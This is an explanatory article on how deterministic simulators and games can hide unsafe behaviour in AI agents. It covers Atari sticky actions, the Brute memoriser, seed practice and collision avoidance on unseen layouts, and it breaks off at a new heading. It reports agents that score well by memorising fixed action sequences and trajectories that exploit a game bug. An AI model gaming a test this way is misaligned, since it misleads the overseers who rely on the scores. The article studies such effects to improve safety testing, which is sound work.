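# Deterministic test environments and the safety methods that depend on them

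## What a deterministic test environment is and how it can hide unsafe behaviour

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always produces the same next state, whereas in a stochastic environment the next state can vary according to a probability distribution. Researchers test AI systems, including for safety, in simulators, games and mock websites, many of which are deterministic or nearly so. In a typical safety study, researchers add a protective method to an AI system, run the system in a simulator and report that the method reduced the number of failures, such as collisions, deleted files or harmful answers. If nothing in the simulator varies, the reduction may depend on that lack of variation, and the researchers cannot tell from the count alone whether it does.

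### States, actions and transition probabilities

This section's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action. An episode is one run from start to end, such as one game or one drive.

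The standard model that ties these together is the Markov decision process. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the transition probabilities

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a),$$

where p(s'|s,a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

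In this notation, an environment is deterministic if, for every pair (s, a), a single s' has probability 1. A function s' = f(s, a) can then replace the probabilities. Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, point out that papers on robot control usually write p even though the standard benchmarks are deterministic. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes environments with deterministic or nearly deterministic transitions as "not uncommon in existing benchmarks".

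The probability of a whole episode is a product. Leaving out a factor for random rewards, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$p(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its start state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses. If all three are deterministic, one sequence of states and actions has probability 1, and every episode repeats it. A test can also fix one of the three and leave the others random, so it helps to check which parts of a test vary.

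### Where randomness can be missing

The table lists six places to look and the safety methods each mainly concerns. "Layout" means the arrangement of start, goal, obstacles and hazards in one episode.

| Source of variation | A test without it | Safety methods that it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Action effects | Every command works exactly as intended | Shields, which block or replace actions that a model of the environment marks as unsafe; constrained reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to keep its average number of safety violations within a budget |
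| Start state and layout | Start, goal and hazards stay in the same places | Learned collision avoidance; side-effect penalties, which lower the reward for changes that the task did not require |
| Observations | Sensors show the true state | Safety filters, controllers that change a proposed action as little as needed to keep a system in a safe set |
| Other agents | Pedestrians, drivers or opponents repeat the same moves | Collision avoidance; safe driving policies |
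| Tool replies | A search engine, database or website returns the same text each time | Safeguards for language models that act through software tools |
| The tested system's own sampling | A language model gives one fixed answer per prompt | Red-teaming, the search for prompts that draw harmful output from a model |

Unreliable actions have a simple formal description. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark that adds several kinds of randomness to Atari games, treat them as a noisy channel. The agent intends action a, the environment executes action ã with probability C(ã|a), and the transition probabilities become

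$$p_{\text{noisy}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a} C(\tilde a \mid a)\, p(s' \mid s, \tilde a).$$

In a deterministic test, C(a|a) = 1 and the sum has only one term. The best-known noisy channel is sticky actions, a setting in which an Atari game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. Events can also be random regardless of what the agent does. For example, in one variant of the game Breakout from the same benchmark, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it.

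Random start positions are a popular but partial remedy for determinism. Machado and colleagues observe that the dynamics after the first state are still deterministic, so an agent that memorises one action sequence per start can still do well. Varying the whole layout is harder for the agent. Murphy describes this case as a contextual Markov decision process, in which a hidden parameter sets the rules or the map for each episode. For example, when a video game generates a new level each time, the agent has to cope with the whole family of levels.

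Other agents seem random partly because the system cannot observe everything that determines their behaviour. Andersson and Doherty note that a robot cannot observe what is behind a wall or what another agent has in mind, which makes the environment appear stochastic to it. A driver may brake suddenly for a good reason that the car behind cannot detect, so the braking appears random to that car. In a simulator whose pedestrians follow a script, however, a learning agent can learn the script.

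Language models add the last two rows of the table. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero, also known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists this sampling, the behaviour of external programs and the design of the scoring function as sources of randomness in tests of language-model agents. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. *Retriever* (2026),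 a paper on robot manipulation, mentions that graphics processors may add up numbers in a different order from run to run. This is likely one cause of the variation that remains at temperature zero.

An agent that is robust to one kind of randomness may not be robust to another. Barsainyan and colleagues make this point about sticky actions. In their Breakout experiments, random bounces cut performance to 15% of the baseline. A safety method that works with noisy actions may therefore still depend on a fixed layout or perfect sensors.

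### Open-loop and closed-loop policies

An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it observes, like a person crossing a road with their eyes shut and counting steps. Under a closed-loop policy, the agent chooses each action based on its current observation, as a person does when they watch the traffic while crossing.

In a fully deterministic environment with a fixed start, a fixed sequence of actions can score as well as the best closed-loop policy, which chooses each action based on the current state. From the start state s₀, the policy picks an action a₀, which leads with certainty to s₁ = f(s₀, a₀). Its action in s₁ is therefore known before the episode begins, and so is every later state and action. Replaying those actions without observing the state would earn exactly the same reward. Andersson and Doherty write that the optimal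 policy reduces to a trajectory from start to goal. The score doesn't measure what the policy would do just off that trajectory, which is a problem for safety because accidents tend to begin with small deviations.

In an example that Murphy reproduces, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Moving down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever the second move is. Moving up first leads with equal probability to one of two places. In one, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing; in the other, these rewards are reversed. An open-loop plan, which fixes both moves in advance, earns 15 on average if it starts with up, so the best such plan starts with down and earns 20. A closed-loop policy can move up, observe where it has landed and earn 30 every time. Without the randomness, an open-loop plan can also earn 30, so a test would not reveal whether an agent uses what it observes.

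However, open-loop control can sometimes be the more robust option. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) drove simulated walking robots with simple oscillators that swing the joints periodically. The oscillators performed respectably in five environments with a tiny fraction of the usual number of parameters. When sensor noise or sensor failure was added, the learned policies were more prone to lose performance than the oscillators, which don't read the sensors and so aren't affected by their faults. A policy that ignores its sensors may still fall over if the floor moves.

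### Twenty steps beside a hazard

Suppose an agent has to walk 20 steps along the edge of a trench. In the deterministic version each step goes where the agent steers it, and the number of accidents is zero in any number of episodes. Now give each step a 2.5% chance of a sideways slip into the trench, independently of the other steps. The agent gets through one step with probability 0.975 and through all twenty with probability 0.975²⁰, about 0.60. The chance of at least one accident is

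$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40.$$

The policy is the same in both versions. It always had a 40% accident risk in any world where feet slip, but the deterministic test could not detect it.

The problem gets worse if there is a second route one cell further from the trench, where it takes two slips to fall in. An open-loop policy that carries on along the edge after its first slip falls in if two or more of its twenty steps go wrong, which happens about 9% of the time. A closed-loop policy that steps back at once falls in only if it slips twice in a row, which happens about 1.2% of the time over twenty moves. The true risks are therefore roughly 40% on the original route, and 9% and 1% for the two policies on the second, but none of the three ever falls in during the deterministic test. If the safer route takes a couple of extra moves and the test rewards speed, the most dangerous policy scores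 highest.

The 2.5% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that slips are independent. If slips cluster, as they would on a wet day, the same average rate affects fewer episodes, so the 40% figure would be lower. A test can measure the slip rate or the clustering only if it includes some chance of slipping.

### A thousand identical episodes, and two kinds of seed

Many repetitions can't make up for a simple test when the test is deterministic. A thousand runs of the deterministic walk all yield the same list of states, so the sample size is one. A confidence bound on the violation rate (the share of episodes that break the safety requirement) would be badly wrong if it were calculated with a sample size of a thousand.

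Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. They consider an agent that makes N attempts at each of M tasks and has a success probability ρ on each task, which differs from task to task with variance τ². If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right).$$

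More attempts shrink only the second term. In a safety test, each task is a layout and a success is an attempt with no violation. If both the agent and the environment are deterministic, every ρ is 0 or 1, so ρ(1−ρ) is zero and N drops out of the formula. If such an agent breaks the requirement in 20% of all layouts, τ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the standard error of the measured rate is 0.4 with one layout and 0.04 with a hundred, no matter how often the researchers repeat each layout.

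Adding noise to the simulator solves this only if the noise differs between episodes. Computers produce random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence after it. *Retriever* describes a policy that acts randomly as a deterministic function with random bits as an extra input. If the seed is fixed, those bits are the same each time. Someone who runs the slippery walk a thousand times, starting from the same seed each time, gets the same slips in the same places. The record has a 60% chance of showing no accidents and a 40% chance of showing an accident in every episode.

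A training seed fixes one training run, including the initial weights of a neural network and the random moves by which the agent explores, while an evaluation seed fixes one test episode, including its layout and its slips. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to one rat. Using several training seeds shows whether a method reliably produces safe agents, and using several evaluation seeds shows whether one agent is safe in different situations. A paper that reports "five seeds" may therefore have tested five agents in a single situation.

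Published studies differ in how they vary training and evaluation seeds. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), a study of what agents learn when someone overrides their actions, gave each training run its own seed, with up to 100 runs per agent and environment, but used seed 0 for every evaluation run. This probably mattered little, since the evaluation runs only tracked training progress and the main results came from direct analysis of the final policies. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of teams of cooperating agents, used about 12,000 training worlds and tested every reported number on 100 separate worlds that no agent had met in training. It used only one random seed for the training process, so it presents its comparisons as conditional on that seed. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) used eight training seeds and 100 held-out episodes per policy, and its error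 intervals reflect variation across episodes but not across training seeds.

Some tasks require an agent to train on more situations than others before it can handle new ones. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent trained on a single seed began every episode in the same state. In a simple environment, training on around ten seeds was enough for good results on 100 test seeds. In a throwing task with one additional free variable, agents trained on 100 seeds still did worse on new ones.

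### What a safety claim covers, and why researchers like determinism

The claim "this method prevents collisions" covers a range of situations, even if it doesn't specify them. It means that the violation rate stays below some level when the start, layout, noise and other agents follow some distribution D. A deterministic test with a fixed start supports the claim only for a D that contains one episode. Applying the claim to other episodes requires a separate argument that they would go the same way.

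Milletarì and Kundu make the same distinction for benchmarks of language-model agents, between performance on a fixed set of tasks and performance on the wider population of tasks. Repeated attempts can measure the first to any desired precision, but even perfect knowledge of it leaves uncertainty about tasks outside the set. More attempts also cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

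Deterministic tests are still useful for safety. A failure in one is a real failure, so it can disprove a safety claim even when a pass would not prove it. And if the deployed system will also start from a fixed state and face no noise, as a machine in a closed factory cell nearly does, the test conditions match those the safety claim covers.

Deterministic environments also have practical advantages, the first of which is reproducibility. *WebArena* (2023), a set of mock websites for testing web agents, avoids live sites because unpredictable changes in their content and configuration make fair comparison over time difficult. *WebForge* (2026) reports that an earlier project found 12% of a sample of live-web tasks had expired within a year. *ClawBench* (2026) describes a trade-off between perfect reproducibility in the sandbox and authentic but variable conditions on the live web.

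Determinism also makes debugging much easier. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten mock websites with 1,800 tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They could therefore compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, find the last state the two shared, and identify the decision that caused the failure. The comparison would be much less clear on a live site, where a page may differ between two visits.

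Controlling randomness also reduces the number of runs an experiment needs. Patterson and colleagues consider it an error not to control seeds in simulation, because if two methods face the same start states and begin from the same initial weights, the two share much of the random variation and fewer runs are enough to tell them apart. They also allow as few as three runs where agent and environment are both deterministic, which saves a lot of time when each run takes days.

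Most of these benefits do not require a deterministic environment. A simulator with random slips, layouts and pedestrians is just as reproducible if the researchers publish their evaluation seeds, and they can test two methods on the same hundred random episodes as easily as on the same single episode. *TANDEM* compares its methods in this way. Researchers lose this option only when the randomness comes from outside the simulator, as with a live website or a commercial language model whose servers they do not control.

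## Atari agents that memorised their moves

Researchers can find out whether a method relies on determinism by adding a little randomness to its test and seeing whether the score drops. They worked out how to do this on Atari games, mostly between 2015 and 2017, because some agents scored highly without having learned to react to the game. That work was about game scores, but the same test works for a safety method if researchers count violations instead of points.

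### A console with no random numbers

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agent receives the screen image, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions and earns the game's points as its reward.

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so programmers wrote a pseudo-random number generator into the game, with its seed fixed in the cartridge, and advanced it once per frame from the title screen onwards (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*). A human takes an unpredictable time to start playing, so each game began at a different point in the sequence. A program that always starts on the same frame removes that variation. ALE also contains code to guarantee the same starting configuration every time, as Machado and colleagues explain, so almost all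 the games are deterministic.

### The Brute

Some members of Machado's team had built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It works as follows.

1. The Brute keeps a tree of histories. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations since the start of the game, and each one the Brute has met is a node in the tree.
2. When the Brute first tries an action at a node, it records the reward and the node that follows. In a deterministic game one sample is enough.
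3. At the end of an episode, the Brute works back from the last node to the root and updates the value of each action along the path:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b),$$

where h′ is the history that follows when the agent takes action a after history h, and r(h,a) is the reward. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the value is the best score the Brute has so far achieved from that point.

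4. In the next episode, the Brute replays the best trajectory it has found, with an occasional random action in search of a better one. Random actions become rarer at nodes it has visited often, so the opening settles first and the search moves to later parts of the game.

The result is an open-loop policy, which chooses moves without using what is on the screen. The Brute also can't generalise, because it assigns even almost identical screens to separate nodes if the moves that led to them differ.

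In a 2015 evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues tested it on five games with a different protocol, which averaged scores over the last 100 episodes of training after 50 million frames. The Brute won clearly at Asterix and Space Invaders but lost at the other three. At Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored 1.1 against about 32 for its rivals.

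### What kind of noise exposes a memoriser?

Hausknecht and Stone used simulated evolution to produce two neural network agents. Memorizing-NEAT evolved on fully deterministic games, while randomized-NEAT evolved on the same games with a random action 0.5% of the time. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in the deterministic games but tolerated noise better. They then ran both agents on 61 games with different kinds of randomness.

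The researchers wanted noise that would lower the memorising agent's score but not the other agent's. In general, added noise should hurt only methods that exploit determinism. If a researcher tests a single agent and its score falls, either the agent relied on determinism or the noise made the game harder for every agent. Testing a second agent that is known not to rely on determinism helps to show which explanation is right.

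Replacing just 0.5% of actions with random ones wrecked the memorising agent's scores. Repeating the previous action for an extra frame was just as effective against the memoriser and had very little effect on the other agent. The evidence is fairly thin, with one evaluation of the 61 games at each noise level, and Hausknecht and Stone accept that randomness added to a game from outside will always lower a learning agent's performance somewhat. No kind of noise can therefore meet the rule fully, though some come closer than others.

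### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues, with Hausknecht now among them, turned action repetition into a standard option for ALE under the name sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where A with subscript t−1 is the action the game executed on the previous frame and ς is the stickiness, normally 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of ALE's current documentation, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag.

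If the agent keeps pressing the same new button, the press takes effect k frames late with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame. A player who watches the screen can correct for this delay, but a memorised sequence can't. If the sequence contains twenty changes of action that must each take effect on an exact frame, it succeeds with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

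Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two methods that learn from the screen. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST estimates it with a simpler linear formula and hand-designed features. Each method trained and played under the same conditions, so the Brute had 50 million frames to adapt to the noise.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
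|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic test, the Brute had twice DQN's score on both Asterix and Space Invaders. With noise added, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and hardly changed elsewhere, so it now outscored the Brute on both games.

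Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair as a comparison between the two algorithms, but Sarsa(λ) lost between 10% and 19% of its score in four of the five games. On Space Invaders it lost 140 points, over 24 runs per setting with standard deviations of 86 and 31, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. The experiment can't show whether Sarsa(λ) had learned timing tricks that depended on determinism or sticky actions made the game slightly harder for it.

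### Other ways to add randomness

Several research groups had already tried their own remedies. Machado and colleagues compared the main ones.

| Method | What varies | Can a memoriser still do well? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial no-ops | The agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the start | Yes | No effect in some games, such as Freeway |
| Human starts | Play begins at a random point from a human's game | Yes | Scores from different starts are not comparable |
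| Uniform action noise | A random legal action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | Not easily | One wrong move can be fatal |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | Not easily | The agent can't react while an action lasts |
| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes repeats | Not easily | Slight loss of control |

An agent that trains with random initial no-ops can still memorise one sequence of moves for each possible start, and with at most 30 no-ops there are only 31 starts. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well under these conditions. When Hausknecht and Stone added up to 499 no-ops, the memorising agent's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero anyway, but that agent had evolved with a single start. The long random waits also hurt randomized-NEAT badly, so they did poorly on both halves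 of the design rule.

Uniform action noise has the opposite fault. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge, so a single random action at the edge can kill a player who has done nothing wrong. With sticky actions, a careful player can switch to "do nothing" before landing on the edge, and the earlier jump will probably not repeat long enough to carry the player off.

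A safety researcher may want to keep noise that is unfair in a test of playing skill, such as random sideways moves near a ledge. If a real robot's wheels can slip in any direction, those moves are part of the risk, and an agent that stays away from the ledge deserves the better score.

### Accidental reliance and deliberate use

The Brute exploited determinism on purpose, but *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports a case that looks accidental. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a dungeon full of traps, and rewards are so rare that researchers often give the agent a curiosity bonus, typically for reaching situations it predicts badly. One such method, BYOL-Explore, did well in the original game, which is largely deterministic. With sticky actions and only the curiosity bonus as a guide, it made almost no progress from the start, probably because random events stay unpredictable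 however often the agent sees them, so it keeps getting the bonus for them.

A redesigned version, BYOL-Hindsight, performed as well as the original when there were no sticky actions and found most of the rooms when there were, so the noise had not made the dungeon impossible to explore. The comparison used three seeds.

*Go-Explore* (2019) shows that a method can openly exploit determinism and still be tested fairly. It first searched a deterministic version of Montezuma's Revenge for good trajectories, reaching a mean score of 57,439, then trained a policy to follow them under noise. The paper reported the scores from the deterministic phase separately from the final ones. The search also found a bug in the game, which the best trajectory exploited in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level. The researchers filtered out these trajectories before training the policy. A follow-up, *First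 return, then explore* (2020), tested the final policies with sticky actions and no-ops together.

### Are sticky actions standard now?

Sticky actions are recommended and common, but they were adopted slowly, and many experiments still run without them. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) turned them on by default in *Dopamine*, a software framework for Atari research, and noted that the published versions of four leading agents, including DQN, had all run without them. In Seaquest, the best agent under the published settings was no longer the best under the new defaults. Several other settings had also changed, so sticky actions may not be the cause.

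ALE has enabled sticky actions by default since version 0.5.0, but researchers usually use it through ready-made environments, which may set a different default. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two families. The v5 versions use a repeat probability of 0.25, while the NoFrameskip-v4 versions, which the page calls the most popular, use zero. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel, also labels its environments v5, but its *Atari* documentation gives a default repeat probability of zero, with up to 30 no-ops at the start.

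Recent papers randomise Atari games differently. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) trains and tests on 57 games with a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines the same probability with no-ops. *ANO* (2026) uses EnvPool's v5 environments with up to 30 no-ops and describes this as standard. Unless the researchers changed EnvPool's default repeat probability, their games were deterministic after the opening no-ops. Readers therefore need to know the repeat probability itself, because the version label doesn't determine it.

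### Randomness beyond the joystick

Sticky actions only make the agent's own controls unreliable. With STORI, Barsainyan and colleagues extended the idea to five types of randomness:

- **Action-dependent noise:** the game does not always carry out the chosen action.
- **Random events:** something happens whatever the agent does.
- **Concept drift:** the rules change over time.
- **Representation:** the screen contains the needed information, but the agent has to learn to extract it.
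- **Missing information:** the screen leaves out something important, such as the position of the ball.

DreamerV3 and STORM each learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the environment will do next, and use it to train their policy. Each method trained for 100,000 steps on normal and modified versions of four games, with three seeds. When a random action replaced the chosen one 30% of the time, DreamerV3's score at Boxing fell from 84 to 39 and STORM's from 86 to 29. According to the paper's text, random bounces in Breakout cut scores to 15% of the baseline, but the figures in its results table work out to 23% for DreamerV3 and 68% for STORM.

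These drops do not show that either method had exploited determinism. Both trained on the noisy versions, and an agent that loses control 30% of the time will score lower at Boxing however well it has learned. STORI has no reference player to show how much of the loss was unavoidable, so it measures how well agents cope with randomness.

Barsainyan and colleagues ran a more revealing test on the world models themselves. They used a version of BankHeist, a game about robbing banks, in which the robber jumps to another city with probability 0.001 at each step. They repeated one action for 1,000 steps and compared the game's variance with the variance the models predicted. The jumps raised the true variance by about 300, but the predicted variance rose by only 0.005 for DreamerV3 and 0.012 for STORM. The models had learned to predict a nearly deterministic game. However, the test covered one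 action in one game, and the models had few examples to learn from, since about a hundred jumps would occur in 100,000 training steps.

When BankHeist hid the city blocks in 75% of frames, STORM's average score fell from 1,016 to 43, but DreamerV3's rose from 562 to 850, with large differences between seeds. DreamerV3 had found an odd strategy of staying near the city gates, moving from city to city and robbing whichever banks were close by. Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that it had avoided the randomness by turning the game into a series of nearly deterministic pieces. Such an agent could record few violations in a safety test and still be unable to handle noise it can't avoid.

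## Collision avoidance learned on a few fixed layouts

Sticky actions leave an Atari game's walls and hazards in the same places every time. Fixed layouts are a particular problem for collision avoidance, because a robot that avoids every obstacle on its training maps may only have learned where those obstacles are. To test for this, researchers train an agent on a limited set of layouts and count its accidents on layouts that weren't used in training.

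### Lava on unseen maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, ran this check in two simulated worlds. The first was a gridworld, a small map of square cells. The agent had to uncover the map as it moved, get around walls and reach a goal without stepping into lava, which counted as a catastrophe. The researchers trained DQN agents on different numbers of maps, then tested them on new maps from the same distribution with no further learning.

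Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still walked into lava on new ones. Catastrophes on new maps continued even after an agent had reached near-optimal performance on 1,000 training maps, so testing only on the training maps would not have revealed the problem.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an ensemble of nine DQN networks. The agent averages their value estimates Qᵢ(s, a) and takes the action with the highest result:

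$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} Q_i(s,a).$$

The networks are expected to agree about familiar situations but make different mistakes in unfamiliar ones. A blog post from the research group, OATML (2019), shows a state in which moving left is fatal. One of the nine networks favoured that move, but the average did not.

The other remedy was a blocker, a classifier trained to recognise dangerous actions. It stopped the agent from taking any action it rated as more than 50% likely to be catastrophic. These changes significantly reduced catastrophes, even with few training maps, and did not lower the share of maps the agent solved. Some catastrophes remained, perhaps because a learned blocker can also misclassify actions on unfamiliar maps.

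The second world was CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, in which the agent runs and jumps past hazards such as lava. The researchers trained an ensemble of five agents with PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy through small updates. Averaging over the ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. OATML suspects that averaging made the agent switch between the plans of different ensemble members, so its actions were no longer consistent over time. This does not matter in the gridworld, where a move takes effect at once.

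Kenton and colleagues also tested whether disagreement within the ensemble could be used to warn a human to take over. For each state, they combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates into a score, and raised an alarm when the score crossed a threshold. They ran this once on each of 1,000 unseen levels. With 10 training levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or after training on 200 levels, and catastrophes ten steps away were much harder to predict in general.

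This limits how useful the alarm would be. If the agent is already falling towards lava, a warning one step before landing comes too late for a human with the same controls to save it.

### How an agent comes to rely on the layout

DeepMind (2017) gives a simple example of the mechanism. An agent trained on one map learned to avoid the lava there, but when the researchers moved the lava, the agent ran straight into it. On the training map, the rules "stay off lava" and "stay out of these particular cells" produce the same moves and the same reward, so training doesn't favor the first rule over the second.

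With several maps, the agent can't rely on one list of cells, but it may recognise which map it is on and follow a route that works there. It may also learn a habit that happens to be safe on those maps, such as keeping to the left-hand wall.

Training on N layouts directly reduces the violation rate only on those layouts, but a safety claim covers a wider distribution. If a shortcut causes an accident on a fraction q of the layouts in that distribution, the chance that it causes none on N independent training layouts is (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is 10%, this chance is 35% for ten layouts and 0.5% for fifty. If q is 0.1%, the chance is still 37% for 1,000 layouts. Adding layouts therefore first exposes the shortcuts that fail often and can leave rarer failures undetected, which is consistent with the catastrophes that remained in the gridworld after 1,000 maps. The calculation is only a rough guide,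 since a neural network may combine many shortcuts and may keep one that failed a few times in training.

### A robot among static and moving obstacles

Andersson and Doherty compared a fixed layout with a changing one in a deliberately simple task. Their robot was a point with no inertia that moved exactly as commanded, at up to 2 metres per second along each axis. It had to stay near the centre of a 3-by-3-metre square while avoiding three round obstacles, each a metre wide. The collision penalty was large enough that leaving the centre was always better than a significant collision.

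In the first version, the obstacles stood still in the same positions in every episode, and the robot always started in nearly the same place. PPO learned this version within 0.5 million steps. In the second version, the robot started in a random place, and the obstacles moved towards random destinations at up to 1 metre per second and were slower and less agile than the robot.

After 40 million steps of training on the second version, the robot still had 0.1 to 0.2 hard collisions per minute, or roughly one in every 25 to 50 of the 12.8-second episodes. A hard collision is one in which the robot overlaps an obstacle by more than 20%. Extending some runs to 120 million steps with more cautious settings helped only slightly. Safe policies for this task probably exist, because earlier work produced them for harder versions by imitation learning, in which a network copies a competent controller.

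The comparison shows that a method can solve the static version quickly and still fail to learn safe behaviour when trained on moving obstacles. Reporting only the static version would therefore have made collision avoidance look solved. The comparison does not measure how well a policy transfers to a new layout, because Andersson and Doherty trained a separate policy for each version. It also can't separate the effects of the start position and the obstacles' motion, because they changed both together.

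In a smaller experiment, the same researchers kept the layout fixed and randomized only the effects of the robot's actions. The robot moved along a line and had to get as close as possible to a single static obstacle without touching it. PPO explores by adding random variation to its actions, and the researchers fixed this variation at either a high or a low level. The low level slowed learning severely when noise disturbed the robot's motion, but the level made little difference when the robot moved exactly as commanded. A safe final policy needs little random variation, so this slowdown may partly explain the collisions that persisted among moving obstacles.

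These experiments show why a fixed layout and actions that always have the same effect are separate weaknesses in a test. If researchers put a robot with slipping wheels in the same corridor every time, they can't tell whether it has memorised the corridor. If they change the corridor each time but use a robot whose wheels never slip, they can't tell whether it drives too close to the walls for wheels that do.

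### From one road map to a thousand

*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads. The program picks a road block at random from seven types, such as a curve, a ramp or a roundabout, and randomises its dimensions. It joins the block to the existing road, checks that the roads don't overlap and goes back a step if it can't find a block that fits. Other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

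Each seed produces one deterministic scene, so the researchers could use different seeds for training and test scenes. The software also has to keep the two sets separate. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports its held-out results after fixing a seed leak in MetaDrive, PGDrive's successor.

PGDrive trained agents on seven sets of scenes, ranging from 1 scene to 1,000, and tested them all on the same unseen scenes. It used PPO and SAC, an algorithm that reuses past experience more efficiently, and repeated every experiment five times. Agents trained on one scene performed much worse in testing than in training. With more training scenes, the test success rate rose, and the car crashed and left the road less often. With the larger sets, test performance could match training performance. Training performance also fell somewhat as the number of scenes grew, as one would expect if agents with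 only a few scenes had been fitting their behaviour to those scenes.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in the successor, *MetaDrive*, which can also import recorded traffic. Agents trained on more real scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, did better on unseen ones. Above 100 training scenes, the agents scored slightly higher on the test scenes than on the training scenes, perhaps because the researchers had picked the test scenes by hand and left some faulty ones in the training set. Training on more generated maps reduces the gap between training and test performance on generated roads, but it did not improve performance on the real scenes, whose roads came from a different distribution.

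The kind of variety also mattered within PGDrive. An agent trained on 100 maps with three road blocks each did better on new three-block maps than one trained on 300 single-block maps, though both learned their training maps. Similarly, an agent trained with varying traffic density did better than one trained with a fixed density, even in traffic heavier than either had trained in.

The researchers also tested two versions of PPO meant to make driving safer. They scattered obstacles on the road and counted each crash as a cost. One version used a fixed penalty for crashes, and the other used the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average cost within a budget. When trained on few scenes, both versions had a low cost in training but a high cost on the new roads used for testing. In PGDrive, the Lagrangian version's test cost was about 50% lower than that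 of the fixed-penalty version.

In MetaDrive's results, SAC with the Lagrangian method stayed within the budget of 1 cost per episode as training progressed, but in the test it averaged 1.90, with a standard deviation of 0.44. PPO with the Lagrangian method averaged 1.82 in the test. Both were safer than SAC with a fixed penalty, which averaged 3.38, but both far exceeded the budget.

### A robot on 250 obstacle courses

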